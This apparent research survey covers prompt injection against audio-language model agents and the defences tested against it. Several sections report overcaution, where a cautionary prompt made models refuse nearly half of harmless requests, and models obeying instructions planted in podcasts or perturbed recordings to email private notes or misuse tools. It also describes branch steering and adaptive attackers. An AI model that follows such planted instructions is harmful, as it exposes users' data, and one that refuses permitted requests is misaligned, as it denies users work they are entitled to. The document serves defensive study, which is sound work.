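|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 10% |
| MP3 | 20% | 18% |
| Opus | 19% | 17% |
| DAC (neural codec) | 11% | 6% |
| EnCodec (neural codec) | 11% | 6% |
| Mimi (neural codec) | 9% | 5% |

On unaltered recordings, Whisper got about 5% of words wrong and wav2vec 2.0 about 4%, so the neural codecs undid most of the attack's damage. MP3 and Opus, at the very low quality used here, left wav2vec's transcripts worse than the attack alone had.

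The neural codecs did well in tests against an attacker who didn't know about them. Moderate compression worked best in those tests, because heavy compression damaged the speech and light compression preserved the attack. When Prescott and colleagues tested an attacker who took the codec into account, the advantage of moderate compression largely disappeared. A commonly used test with a codec-aware attacker had missed the problem because its simulated attacker was too weak. They conclude that a codec's apparent robustness can depend on the attack used to measure it. The same applies to any defence tested against only one kind of attacker.

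The study's attacks were only meant to make the transcript wrong. Planting a particular sentence is harder, so re-encoding might protect an agent somewhat better than it did in these tests, but the study did not test that.

#### Rebuilding the sound

*Purification* means removing a perturbation before a model processes the sound. *De-AntiFake* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of method. Simple changes such as compression and smoothing are, by its description, easy to use but "not effective". In the other kind, a generative model rebuilds the recording. The best-known rebuilding method uses diffusion. It adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, and then a network trained to remove noise reconstructs the speech, ideally without the perturbation.

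The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that AudioPure, a diffusion purification system, protects speech recognisers. Evidence for audio-language models is scarce. As late as October 2026, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reported that researchers had mainly studied diffusion purification of audio for speech recognition. Its success there may not carry over to audio-language models. A recogniser only has to recover the words, but people also use audio-language models to identify music or judge a speaker's mood, and a recording rebuilt by purification may have lost the details needed for that.

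Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave a plainly spoken command in place, since its purpose is to keep speech clear.

### Comparing transcripts

A perturbation usually works on a particular recogniser and on the recording as a whole, and defenders can use both facts to detect it. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a method that transcribes a recording in segments and compares the result with a transcript of the whole. The two should largely agree for ordinary speech, but a false sentence is more likely to change when the recogniser receives only part of the sound that produced it. Another method, MVP-EARS, gives the same recording to several recognisers and checks whether their transcripts differ. This would catch some attacks but miss others, since the altered songs made for Kaldi fooled iFLYTEK's software but not DeepSpeech.

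Researchers developed these methods for speech recognisers. The nearest published test on audio-language models is Chen and colleagues' version of WaveGuard, which compared predictions rather than words and did poorly. A company could run a separate recogniser alongside an audio-language model and check whether the model's tool calls had any basis in the transcript or the user's request. This check would miss a plainly spoken instruction, because every recogniser would transcribe it correctly and their transcripts would agree.

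### Guards built for jailbreaks

Most work on protecting audio-language models concerns jailbreaks, and *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls even this work "nascent". Some jailbreak defenses might also help against planted instructions, and the tests give an idea of their drawbacks.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. One defence was a cautionary prompt. The other was VoiceShield, a guard based on Whisper that screens speech before the model answers. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a guard of this type, which transcribes speech while judging whether it is malicious.

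| Defence | Average success of five jailbreak methods | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 17% |
| VoiceShield | 19% | 31% |
| Cautionary prompt | 8% | 46% |

The guard's effect varied widely between attacks. It cut the success rate of openly spoken jailbreaks from 18% to under 1%. But the success rate of the strongest attack, which tried the same request in many voices and speaking styles, fell only from 46% to 44%. The prompt cut that attack's success rate to 10%, but also led to refusals of nearly half of the harmless requests. The harmless requests in this benchmark deliberately resemble harmful ones, so requests to summarise a podcast would probably be refused less often.

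Another defence changes a speech model's internal signals while it is running, without retraining it. Feng and colleagues explain that the method finds the components most sensitive to an attack and replaces or switches off their signals. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) report that it improved robustness to jailbreaks hidden in noise by up to 99%, with little loss of usefulness. In principle, the method could also work against hidden instructions, since they too depend on noise-like changes, but the reported results are for jailbreaks.

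ALMGuard, also from 2025, adds sound in chosen frequency bands to activate the model's safety training. It is less likely to protect an agent processing a podcast. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an instruction to email someone the user's calendar doesn't look harmful unless the model can detect that the user never asked for it.

Results from a commercial model suggest the same weakness. Unlike the other full-access studies, *AudioJailbreak* (2025) also tried recordings made for open models on a closed one, GPT-4o-audio. None of its harmful requests worked, probably because of OpenAI's safety training and filters. It then simulated a third party adding sound to make the model answer ordinary questions with a fixed, rude refusal. This worked at least once in ten tries on roughly 13% to 34% of the questions, depending on the open model used to make the recordings.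 The reply was unhelpful but not dangerous, so a filter for harmful content was unlikely to stop it.

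## Experiments on giving speech and images less authority than text

An agent would depend less on detectors and filters if its model treated every sentence in a podcast as information and never as a command. Developers train models towards this with an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2024 and gives OpenAI's current order, from most to least authority: the company's own system message, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a transcript.

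They define the ranking by the responses it allows. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the sources from highest to lowest. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that would satisfy source *i*, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

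This formula only settles conflicts, and a planted instruction may not conflict with anything. An agent can summarise a podcast and also email the user's notes to a stranger. Read literally, the formula would allow the second task, because one response can follow both the user's request and the podcast's instruction. Gemini 3 Pro did something similar in the tests with overlapping speech, sometimes following both the user and the attacker in the same trial. To protect the user, a recording therefore needs to have no authority at all, not just the lowest rank.

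### Published rules for recordings and attachments

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives quoted text, images, audio, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. The model must treat any instructions in them as information. In one example, a user pastes in an article and asks for an email about it. The article ends with a request to search the user's inbox and forward the results. The model should draft the email and ask whether the user wants it to carry out the article's request.

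Users and developers can give authority to the material an agent processes. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. Similarly, a user might tell an agent to do the exercises in a recorded lecture, and the agent would then have to distinguish the exercises from the lecturer's other requests.

OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule, so the rule has probably stayed the same.

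The rule that a model should take instructions only from unquoted plain text is harder to apply when the user speaks, because a spoken request is audio. A voice assistant presumably relies on the developer's written instructions to give the user's speech authority. A podcast playing in the same room then reaches the model through the same audio channel, which now has that authority.

If an agent's software pastes a transcript into the user's message as plain text, the model receives a stranger's words in a form that normally carries the user's authority. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in marked blocks. If developers haven't done this, the model should try to work out where that text begins and ends.

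Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule that Claude models should treat instructions in documents, search results, tool results and other shared content as information. The passage doesn't mention audio, but a podcast that a user uploads is clearly shared content.

These rules describe what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models don't yet fully follow it.

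### Training models to follow the ranking

Guo and colleagues' training method gives a model tasks with a strict high-ranking instruction, such as to answer in a certain format. During training, a second model writes lower-ranking messages meant to make the first model break the instruction, and a short program checks whether the first model broke it. The tasks are easy so that failures reflect which instructions the model follows rather than what it is able to do. Some tasks penalise needless refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

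After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction in 94% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84%. Against people who adapted their attacks to its answers, it improved from 64% to 88%. Its answers in ordinary chat became slightly worse, with their win rate against an older OpenAI model's answers falling from 71% to 66%.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the same approach, training models on five levels of authority with retrieved content and tool outputs at the bottom. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that developers typically train models on a hierarchy, but that a model can still give too much weight to a lower-ranking request.

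Guo and colleagues used written tasks, so their results can't show whether a model would apply the ranking to speech. Zhan and colleagues trained audio-language models, but on a different skill, ignoring a bystander while listening to a main speaker. Learning this skill, even perfectly, would not teach a model how to respond when the main speaker is a podcast host who addresses it directly.

### Models that favour text over pictures

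Models may already give some kinds of input less authority as a side effect of their training. *Render Before Reading*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Leiden University, uses the term *modality gap* for this difference in how readily a model follows the same instruction given as text, image or speech.

The researchers wrote 21 pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as replying in French and replying in German. They gave six models one instruction as text and the other as writing in a picture, in both orders, using 420 queries per model. When the picture's instruction came alone, the models nearly always followed it, which shows that they could read it and would act on it. When the two competed, every model followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. Kimi-K2.6 clearly favoured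 text, but its exact ratio means little because it followed the picture only about once in 420 queries.

The researchers think this happens because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with written examples. In training, models usually learn to describe pictures and transcribe speech.

A defence called Pictionary relies on models being less likely to follow instructions in images than in text. The agent's software converts all untrusted text, such as web pages and emails, into images before the model receives it. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. The model can still read the untrusted content, but is less likely to act on instructions in it.

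### The test with speech

The researchers also tried the defence with speech. In each trial, they gave a model an article, a piece of code, a CV or an email, and asked for a short summary and answers to three questions. The middle of the document contained an instruction to use a tool for something unrelated, such as transferring money or adding a calendar event. Combining four documents, 14 actions and seven fixed attack texts gave 392 trials. An attack succeeded if the model called the tool, even with the wrong details.

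In one condition the model received the document as text. In the other, a speech generator read the document aloud, and the model received the audio without a transcript.

| Model | Form of the document | Attack success | Questions answered correctly, under attack | Questions answered correctly, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio mini | Text | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio mini | Speech | 1.3% | 91.3% | 95% |
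| Qwen3.5 Omni plus | Text | 50.5% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni plus | Speech | 15.8% | 93.4% | 100% |

Speech made GPT-Audio mini much safer and somewhat less useful. Its success rate without an attack fell from 100% to 95%, but this is weak evidence of a loss in usefulness because the published spread is consistent with a single failure in 20 runs.

Qwen's apparent gain in usefulness is probably misleading. The company's interface rejected one of the seven attack texts before it reached the model, which affected 56 of the text trials. If the researchers counted these as failed attacks and wrong answers, the attack worked in about 59% of the remaining text trials and the answers were right in about 96%. In that case, speech protected Qwen more than the table shows and made it slightly less useful.

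The attack texts probably made the defence look more effective too. Some imitated the layout of code or the markers that chat software puts between messages, which a speech generator can't reproduce faithfully. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because these disguises fail when read aloud, rather than because models are less likely to follow spoken instructions.

In an earlier test by Hou and colleagues, GPT-4o-audio nearly always answered the spoken question instead of the typed one, which suggests that speech doesn't always have less authority than text. The spoken question was on the same subject as the typed one, which may have made it look like part of the task, whereas the planted instructions in the newer test asked for unrelated actions. The two tests also used different models. The gap in authority between speech and text probably depends on both the model and the request.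 The 21 pairs of conflicting instructions would test this better, but the researchers used them only with pictures.

They describe the audio result as a proof of concept and don't recommend using it in products, because generating speech adds delay and cost and limits how long a document can be.

### Podcasts and their transcripts

Pictionary works by converting text, the form that models obey most readily, into another form. A podcast is already speech, so when a model receives the audio directly, there is nothing to convert. Any protection comes from the model already obeying speech less readily than text, and Pictionary can't add to it.

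When an agent works from a transcript, a speech recogniser has already turned the speech into text, which is the reverse of what Pictionary does. If the modality gap holds for speech, this step gives a planted sentence more authority than it had in the recording. Nobody tested this directly in the audio experiment, which started from written documents, but it follows from the same results.

A developer could turn the transcript into pictures before the model reads it. The researchers list meeting transcripts among the documents their defence treats as untrusted. In their tests of agents doing customer service and programming, turning every tool output into pictures raised the price of a session by 26% to 55%. Success on the customer service tasks fell by about 1 to 2 percentage points.

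Reproducing exact characters was a bigger problem. In a separate reading test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano misread more than 7% of words containing a digit, an @ sign or part of a web address. Many of the mistakes were in long strings of digits, so the dates in a podcast would probably come through better than an account number. In programming, where an edit has to match the original code exactly, the share of problems solved fell by 9 or 10 percentage points for two of three models.

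### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Unlike the audio test, the picture tests also included attackers that adapted their wording. With the seven fixed attack texts, converting the documents to pictures cut the attack success rate from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini and from 18% to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two automated attackers then searched for better wording and found attacks that worked through pictures on 17.8% of the tasks for GPT-5.4 mini and 10.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The same attackers succeeded on nearly every task through text.

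The audio test had no such stage, so the 1.3% for GPT-Audio mini may be too low.

The researchers also paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks. The experts could see how the agent responded and which tools it called. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 of these worked on at least one model through text or pictures. The researchers added the attacks found by the automated methods and tried the whole collection on six models in a simulated bank. A task counted as compromised if any attack in the collection worked.

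| Model | Tasks compromised through text | Tasks compromised through pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The defence helped most on models that were easy to attack through text, except for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, where it made almost no difference. The improvements for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were one task each out of about 45, which could easily be due to chance. These two models were already much harder to attack than the others, so training seems to have protected them more than the change to pictures did.

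The researchers had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to act without asking for clarification, because none of the reported attacks worked under its normal instructions. The 97.6% was therefore measured on a less cautious agent than usual. The defence clearly helped that agent, but it might help much less at a company that lets its agent ask questions.

An attacker needs only one instruction that works, so even occasional successes matter. The researchers present Pictionary as an addition to other defences, including controls outside the model.

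### Training that weakens the gap

If models follow instructions less when they appear in pictures because they have rarely been trained to follow them there, then such training should make attacks through pictures more successful. To test this, the researchers turned 12,379 harmless written instructions into pictures and trained three open models (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B) to follow them. The training contained no attacks, but attacks through pictures then succeeded more often on all three models, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

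The experiment had no comparison group trained on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase may come from models becoming more likely to follow instructions in general, rather than those in pictures specifically.

Instruction training seems to widen the gap between text and picture attacks in many models, though it is not the only cause. A comparison of four open models before and after their developers' own instruction training further supports this. In Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of text attacks rose from 2% of tasks before the training to 69% after it, while that of picture attacks rose only from zero to 5%. InternVL3.5-38B already had a large gap before the training, with text attacks working on 50% of tasks and picture attacks on 2%.

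The researchers didn't repeat the training experiment with speech, but it is reasonable to infer that a model trained to obey spoken requests could lose its protection against spoken attacks. Developers have to train voice assistants to obey speech, because an assistant that only transcribed its user's words would be useless. Such training may have removed the gap, which would explain GPT-4o-audio's preference for the spoken question, but Hou and colleagues' experiment can't show that training was the reason.

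A developer might be able to avoid this loss by including many training examples in which the user types a request about a recording and the correct response is to ignore any instructions in it. The model might then learn to follow spoken instructions in a conversation but not in an attached file. This would be harder when the user's voice and the podcast reach the model in the same audio stream.

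### Perturbed recordings and pictures

The modality gap concerns how a model treats words that it recognises as speech or writing, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for AudioHijack, whose altered recordings took over models even when users typed their requests. A computed perturbation can push a model straight towards a particular reply without giving it an instruction that it could ignore. This would explain why Phi-4-Multimodal mostly ignored plainly spoken questions but still misused its tools after receiving altered recordings.

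*Render Before Reading* explicitly excludes such attacks. Pictionary turns text into a new picture, so the attacker controls the words but not the pixels. If the untrusted material is already a picture, such as a screenshot or a scanned document, the defence offers no protection. The same reasoning applies to a recording whose maker controls every detail of the sound.

Studies of pictures show a similar difference between readable instructions and perturbations. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, put written instructions into ordinary photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo. Conspicuous writing made the model produce the chosen output in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the wording. When they blended the writing into the background to make it hard for people to see, the best method worked in up to 64% of trials, and another never exceeded 25%.

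These rates are consistent with the modality gap, because the model received only the photograph. A model will usually follow an instruction in a picture when no written request competes with it, as the six models did in the test with single instructions. The 64% rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of what would happen if a user typed a question about the photograph. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model.

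*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combthe effects of faint writing and a computed perturbation in a picture. The faint writing had little influence by itself unless the user asked about text in the picture. Adding the perturbation strengthened the effect, and the researchers report that the combination beat earlier methods on two tasks with several closed commercial models.

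The attacks using pictures did not use the weights of the target models. Attacking without the weights would have been difficult with sound, because perturbed recordings still transfer poorly between model families. The picture results suggest that keeping a model's weights secret may protect it from perturbed recordings less reliably than the audio experiments alone indicate.

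## System designs that limit what a misled agent can do

Detectors miss some attacks, and training a model to prioritize some instructions over others makes planted instructions less likely to work but doesn't always stop them. A developer can instead assume that some recording will fool the model, and use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do when that happens, so that its permissions don't depend on how the model interprets the recording.

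In the National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 assessment, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C thinks it may never go away in language models and that developers should reduce the harm it can do. They should assume that anyone who can get text into the model can use every tool the model can call.

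David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's material should have only that person's privileges. A podcaster has no right to read a listener's email, so an agent processing the podcast shouldn't be able to either. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from adding the podcast's dates to the listener's calendar when the listener asks, because the podcaster has no right to do that. Practical designs therefore let the user's request determine the actions and prevent the recording from adding any.

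Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They accept that an agent built this way can't do arbitrary tasks, and they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current models.

Limits on tools also catch a failure that checking the model's answer would miss. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* cites a test called GAP, which found cases where a model refused a harmful request in its answer but carried it out through a tool call.

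### One model reads and another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives the untrusted material. The other, the reader, receives that material and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes information between them.

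For a podcast, the planner would send the controller commands to fetch the episode, store it under a label such as VAR1, and get a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the episode to the reader, stores the summary as VAR2, and sends the planner only a notice that the summary is ready. When the planner sends a command to display VAR2, the controller sends the text to the user's screen without passing it through the planner.

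A planted instruction that took full control of the reader still could not make it send an email, but it could make the summary false or add a link to it. Willison recommends that such assistants show only links and images from approved sites, because a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The comment attack on YouTube's Ask Studio used a link in this way.

The reader can pass an answer to the planner if the controller can check it against a fixed list of options, such as "news", "comedy" and "sport". Free text must not reach the planner. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use.

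Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a looser version in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They took 22,899 attack emails from a Microsoft competition and kept the 649 that worked on a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They tried those emails on a pair of agents, one that read email and one that could send it. They also tested a restricted format that required the model to fill in fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items.

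| Defence | Attacks that still worked, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| Restricted format, one agent | 92 (14.2%) |
| Separate agents for reading and sending | 2 (0.3%) |
| Both | 0 |

Most of the protection clearly came from separating the agents. But the sending agent received the other agent's summary, which Willison's rule forbids, and 63.7% of the summaries still contained injected material with both defences. The zero therefore depended partly on the second model not acting on what it read. The competitors had also written their attacks for a single agent, and Cheng and Tsao didn't test attackers who adapted to the new design. They also didn't report how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

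### CaMeL and the tracking of data

Separating the planner model from the reader model doesn't protect the details of an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly calls the reader to find the address. A planted sentence in the notes makes the reader return the attacker's address, so the agent follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

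CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this problem. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted material arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. If it computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

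sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

so anything that the reader extracts from the notes counts as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule written in ordinary code. For email, the rule might allow a recipient only if the address came from a trusted source, and otherwise ask the user. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value also has a list of who may read it, so a rule can stop private notes from going to an outsider even when the address is trustworthy.

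A rule could let the agent add a date mentioned in a podcast to the user's own calendar but never use an email address from the recording. A label marking the date as coming from the recording can't show whether the date is right.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises one criticism of CaMeL's tracking from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which is that a value can keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation.

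*SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a check that allows an action only if the user named the recipient, account or file it affects, or a tool returned that target in a field meant for identities, such as the sender of an email. An address read aloud in a podcast would arrive as free text, so it should fail this check.

### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands parts of a task to others. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

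In a separate test with office, banking, chat and travel tasks, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 may still need such protection, because the benchmark didn't include attackers who adapted to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules about data, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan. Adding rules could block more attacks but would probably interrupt more tasks.

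Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before it had any results. A podcast could easily cause the same problem. If the host says all the tour dates are on the band's website, an ordinary agent might open the site and find them, but a CaMeL agent would return an empty list unless its plan had allowed for that possibility.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about email and calendar assistants. They argue that the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted material, so a fixed plan would usually make the assistant only slightly less useful. They support this with examples rather than measurements, but it seems right for simple requests such as adding dates to a calendar. A fixed plan would fail for a user who asks an agent to carry out whatever tasks came up in a recorded meeting, because the plan then has to come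 from the recording.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one case, a coordinating agent copied text from a website into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The same could happen with dates from a podcast if one agent summarises the episode and another manages the calendar. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data separately from instructions. After that, no attack succeeded, but the fix lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average in the industrial test.

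#### The nearest test to audio

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear there. An average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in earlier text tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction, a much larger loss than in the text tests.

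Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can influence a fixed plan without adding anything to it, which they call *branch steering*. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it. A podcast plan with the branch "if the episode gives no dates, check the show's website" would have a similar weakness. A false answer from the reader could send the agent to the website, but it could not make the agent take an action outside the plan.

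### Narrow formats and few permissions

A field that accepts only a date can't hold a command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices in a folder. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can at worst be counted as an invoice. The guarantee is strong, but it applies only to the restricted field. The summary in Cheng and Tsao's format was still free text, which helps explain why 92 attacks worked when the format was used alone.

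Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. Much of the benefit depends on how developers design the tools. A general calendar tool can read every appointment, delete entries and send invitations, while a narrower one might only add entries to the user's own calendar. If the agent has only the narrower tool, an instruction hidden in a podcast can do little more than make it add unwanted entries, even if the same model processes the podcast and calls the tool.

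Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend both measures for every agent but give no figures for how many tasks the measures prevent agents from completing. A restricted format prevents only the tasks that need something it leaves out. For example, an agent using a tool that can't invite guests can still save dates but can't arrange a meeting.

### The podcast request

Suppose a user types "summarise this podcast and put the dates in my calendar". An agent that combined these designs might write the following plan before anything processed the episode:

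1. Fetch the episode that the user linked to.
2. Have the reader write a summary.
3. Have the reader list up to 20 events, each with a date, a time and a short title.
4. Add the events to the user's own calendar, without guests.
5. Show the summary, without links or images.

The reader has no tools and receives only the episode. The outcomes in this table follow from the design, and nobody has measured them.

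| What a planted instruction might cause | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An email of private notes to a stranger | Blocked, because the plan has no email step and the reader has no notes |
| A file download | Blocked, because the plan fetches only the episode |
| A calendar invitation to a stranger | Blocked, because the tool can't add guests |
| Deleted appointments | Blocked, because the tool can only add entries |
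| A dangerous link in the summary | Blocked as a clickable link, but the summary could still tell the user to visit a site |
| A wrong date or an invented event | Gets through |
| A false or incomplete summary | Gets through |

The errors that get through can still do harm. A user might miss a deadline because of a wrong date, or trust a company that the summary falsely praised. But the podcaster could have caused much the same harm by lying in the episode. The main difference is that a hijacked summary can be false even when everything the host said is accurate.

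Small changes to the request weaken the protection. If the user asks the agent to compare the podcast with their private notes, the reader needs both, and a planted instruction could make it include parts of the notes in the answer. This does no harm if only the user sees the answer, but it would expose those parts of the notes if the plan also included posting the comparison online.

The event titles also stay in the calendar as free text. If another agent reads the calendar next week, a title from the podcast could act as a prompt injection. That agent would need a record that the title came from a stranger, but an ordinary calendar has nowhere to keep one. Information about the source can therefore be lost when data is saved, as it can when one agent hands data to another.

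### What a confirmation has to show

An agent can also ask the user to approve an action. This works only if the user bothers to check the action and can tell a good one from a bad one. Willison expects people to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions. None of the studies of these designs measured how often users catch a bad action, or how many tasks they abandon because of the approval requests.

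A request such as "Add 3 events?" is especially hard to judge for someone who hasn't heard the podcast. A useful message would give each event's full details and their source, for example "Live show in Leeds, Friday 12 March 2027, 19:00, mentioned at 41:20". It would quote the sentence from the transcript and let the user play that part of the audio. It should also give the episode's publication date, because "next Friday" in an old episode can produce a wrong date even without an attack.

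Playing the clip is especially useful against a perturbation. If the transcript contains a sentence about a live show but the clip contains only music, the user has a good reason to reject the event. If the lie is plainly spoken, the clip and transcript match, and the user would have to check the date elsewhere.

The controller should build the message from the details of the actual tool call. If a hijacked reader wrote the message, it could describe a harmless action while the agent prepared a different one. The reader might also supply a false timestamp. A separate speech recogniser could check that the quoted words occur at that time, although a perturbation might fool it too.

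One list with a box beside each event would be better than a separate question for each of twelve dates, which would encourage people to stop reading. The system shouldn't ask about an email the user never requested, because the plan already rules it out and asking would give the attacker a second chance.

For requests that involve email, the message shown to the user should include the recipient, where the address came from, and everything the agent will send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that invisible characters can still hide private data in an email that looks normal. Software should remove these characters before the user reviews the email.

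### Transcripts, music and tone of voice

Keeping a transcript as data helps if only the reader receives it, because this keeps the words away from the planner. If an agent transcribes a podcast and pastes the result into the planner's prompt, having a separate recogniser gives it no protection.

The speech recogniser may itself follow instructions hidden in the audio. Willison (2025) warned in *New audio models from OpenAI* that the company's new speech-to-text models, which are built on language models, appeared to have this problem. If the recogniser has no tools, such instructions could make it produce a false transcript but not send an email.

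An audio-language model can also serve as the reader. In the AudioHijack experiments, the model that processed the altered recording could call tools. If the same recording took over a reader without tools, the tool call would only be text in its answer. Separating the reader from the tools should work equally well against a perturbation and a spoken command, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the model.

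Restricted output formats lose more information from sound than from text. A list of dates, for example, omits the laugh that showed the host was joking about one of them. The developer could add a field with the options "serious", "joking" and "unclear", but only a reader that receives the sound could fill it in reliably. For a song, the reader might choose a title from a catalogue, which leaves little room for a planted instruction but fails if the song isn't listed. Describing the music's mood requires either a fixed list of moods or free text, which should go only to the user.

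A search in December 2026 found no published test of CaMeL or the other separation designs on recordings. Cheng and Tsao used emails, Peters-Gill and colleagues used text, and Foerster and colleagues used screenshots. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* likewise reports that most controls on tools come from research on agents in general, and that there are few tests of complete audio agents. The limits on actions should still work with sound, since they depend on the controller and the tools. The reduction in completed tasks may be different with sound, as the large reduction with screenshots suggests.

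### Live voice

All these designs assume that the planner receives only the user's request. This is easy to arrange when someone types a request and uploads a file. But in a live conversation, the user's words and a podcast playing in the room reach the agent through the same microphone. If the podcast's words get into the request, the planner will write them into the plan, and CaMeL will treat that plan as what the user wanted.

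David C's rule about privileges doesn't solve this either. If an assistant had only the privileges of whoever might be speaking, it could do almost nothing in a room with a television. To make a tool call depend on who is speaking, the system would have to keep a record of who spoke, and to whom, from the microphone to the tool. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* points out that an agent can lose this information before the check. Comparing voices can help, but the defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* raises more false alarms when many people are talking.

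Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an action before confirming it can be much harder through an audio interface than on a screen. A long list of dates, for example, is hard to check by ear. A spoken "yes" comes through the same microphone as any other audio, so a tap on a phone is better evidence that the user agreed.

Developers can restore some of the separation by having the user hold down a button while making a request and treating all other sound as material for the reader. A podcast playing during the request could still be picked up as part of it. The button also makes a voice assistant much less convenient, particularly for someone driving or cooking.
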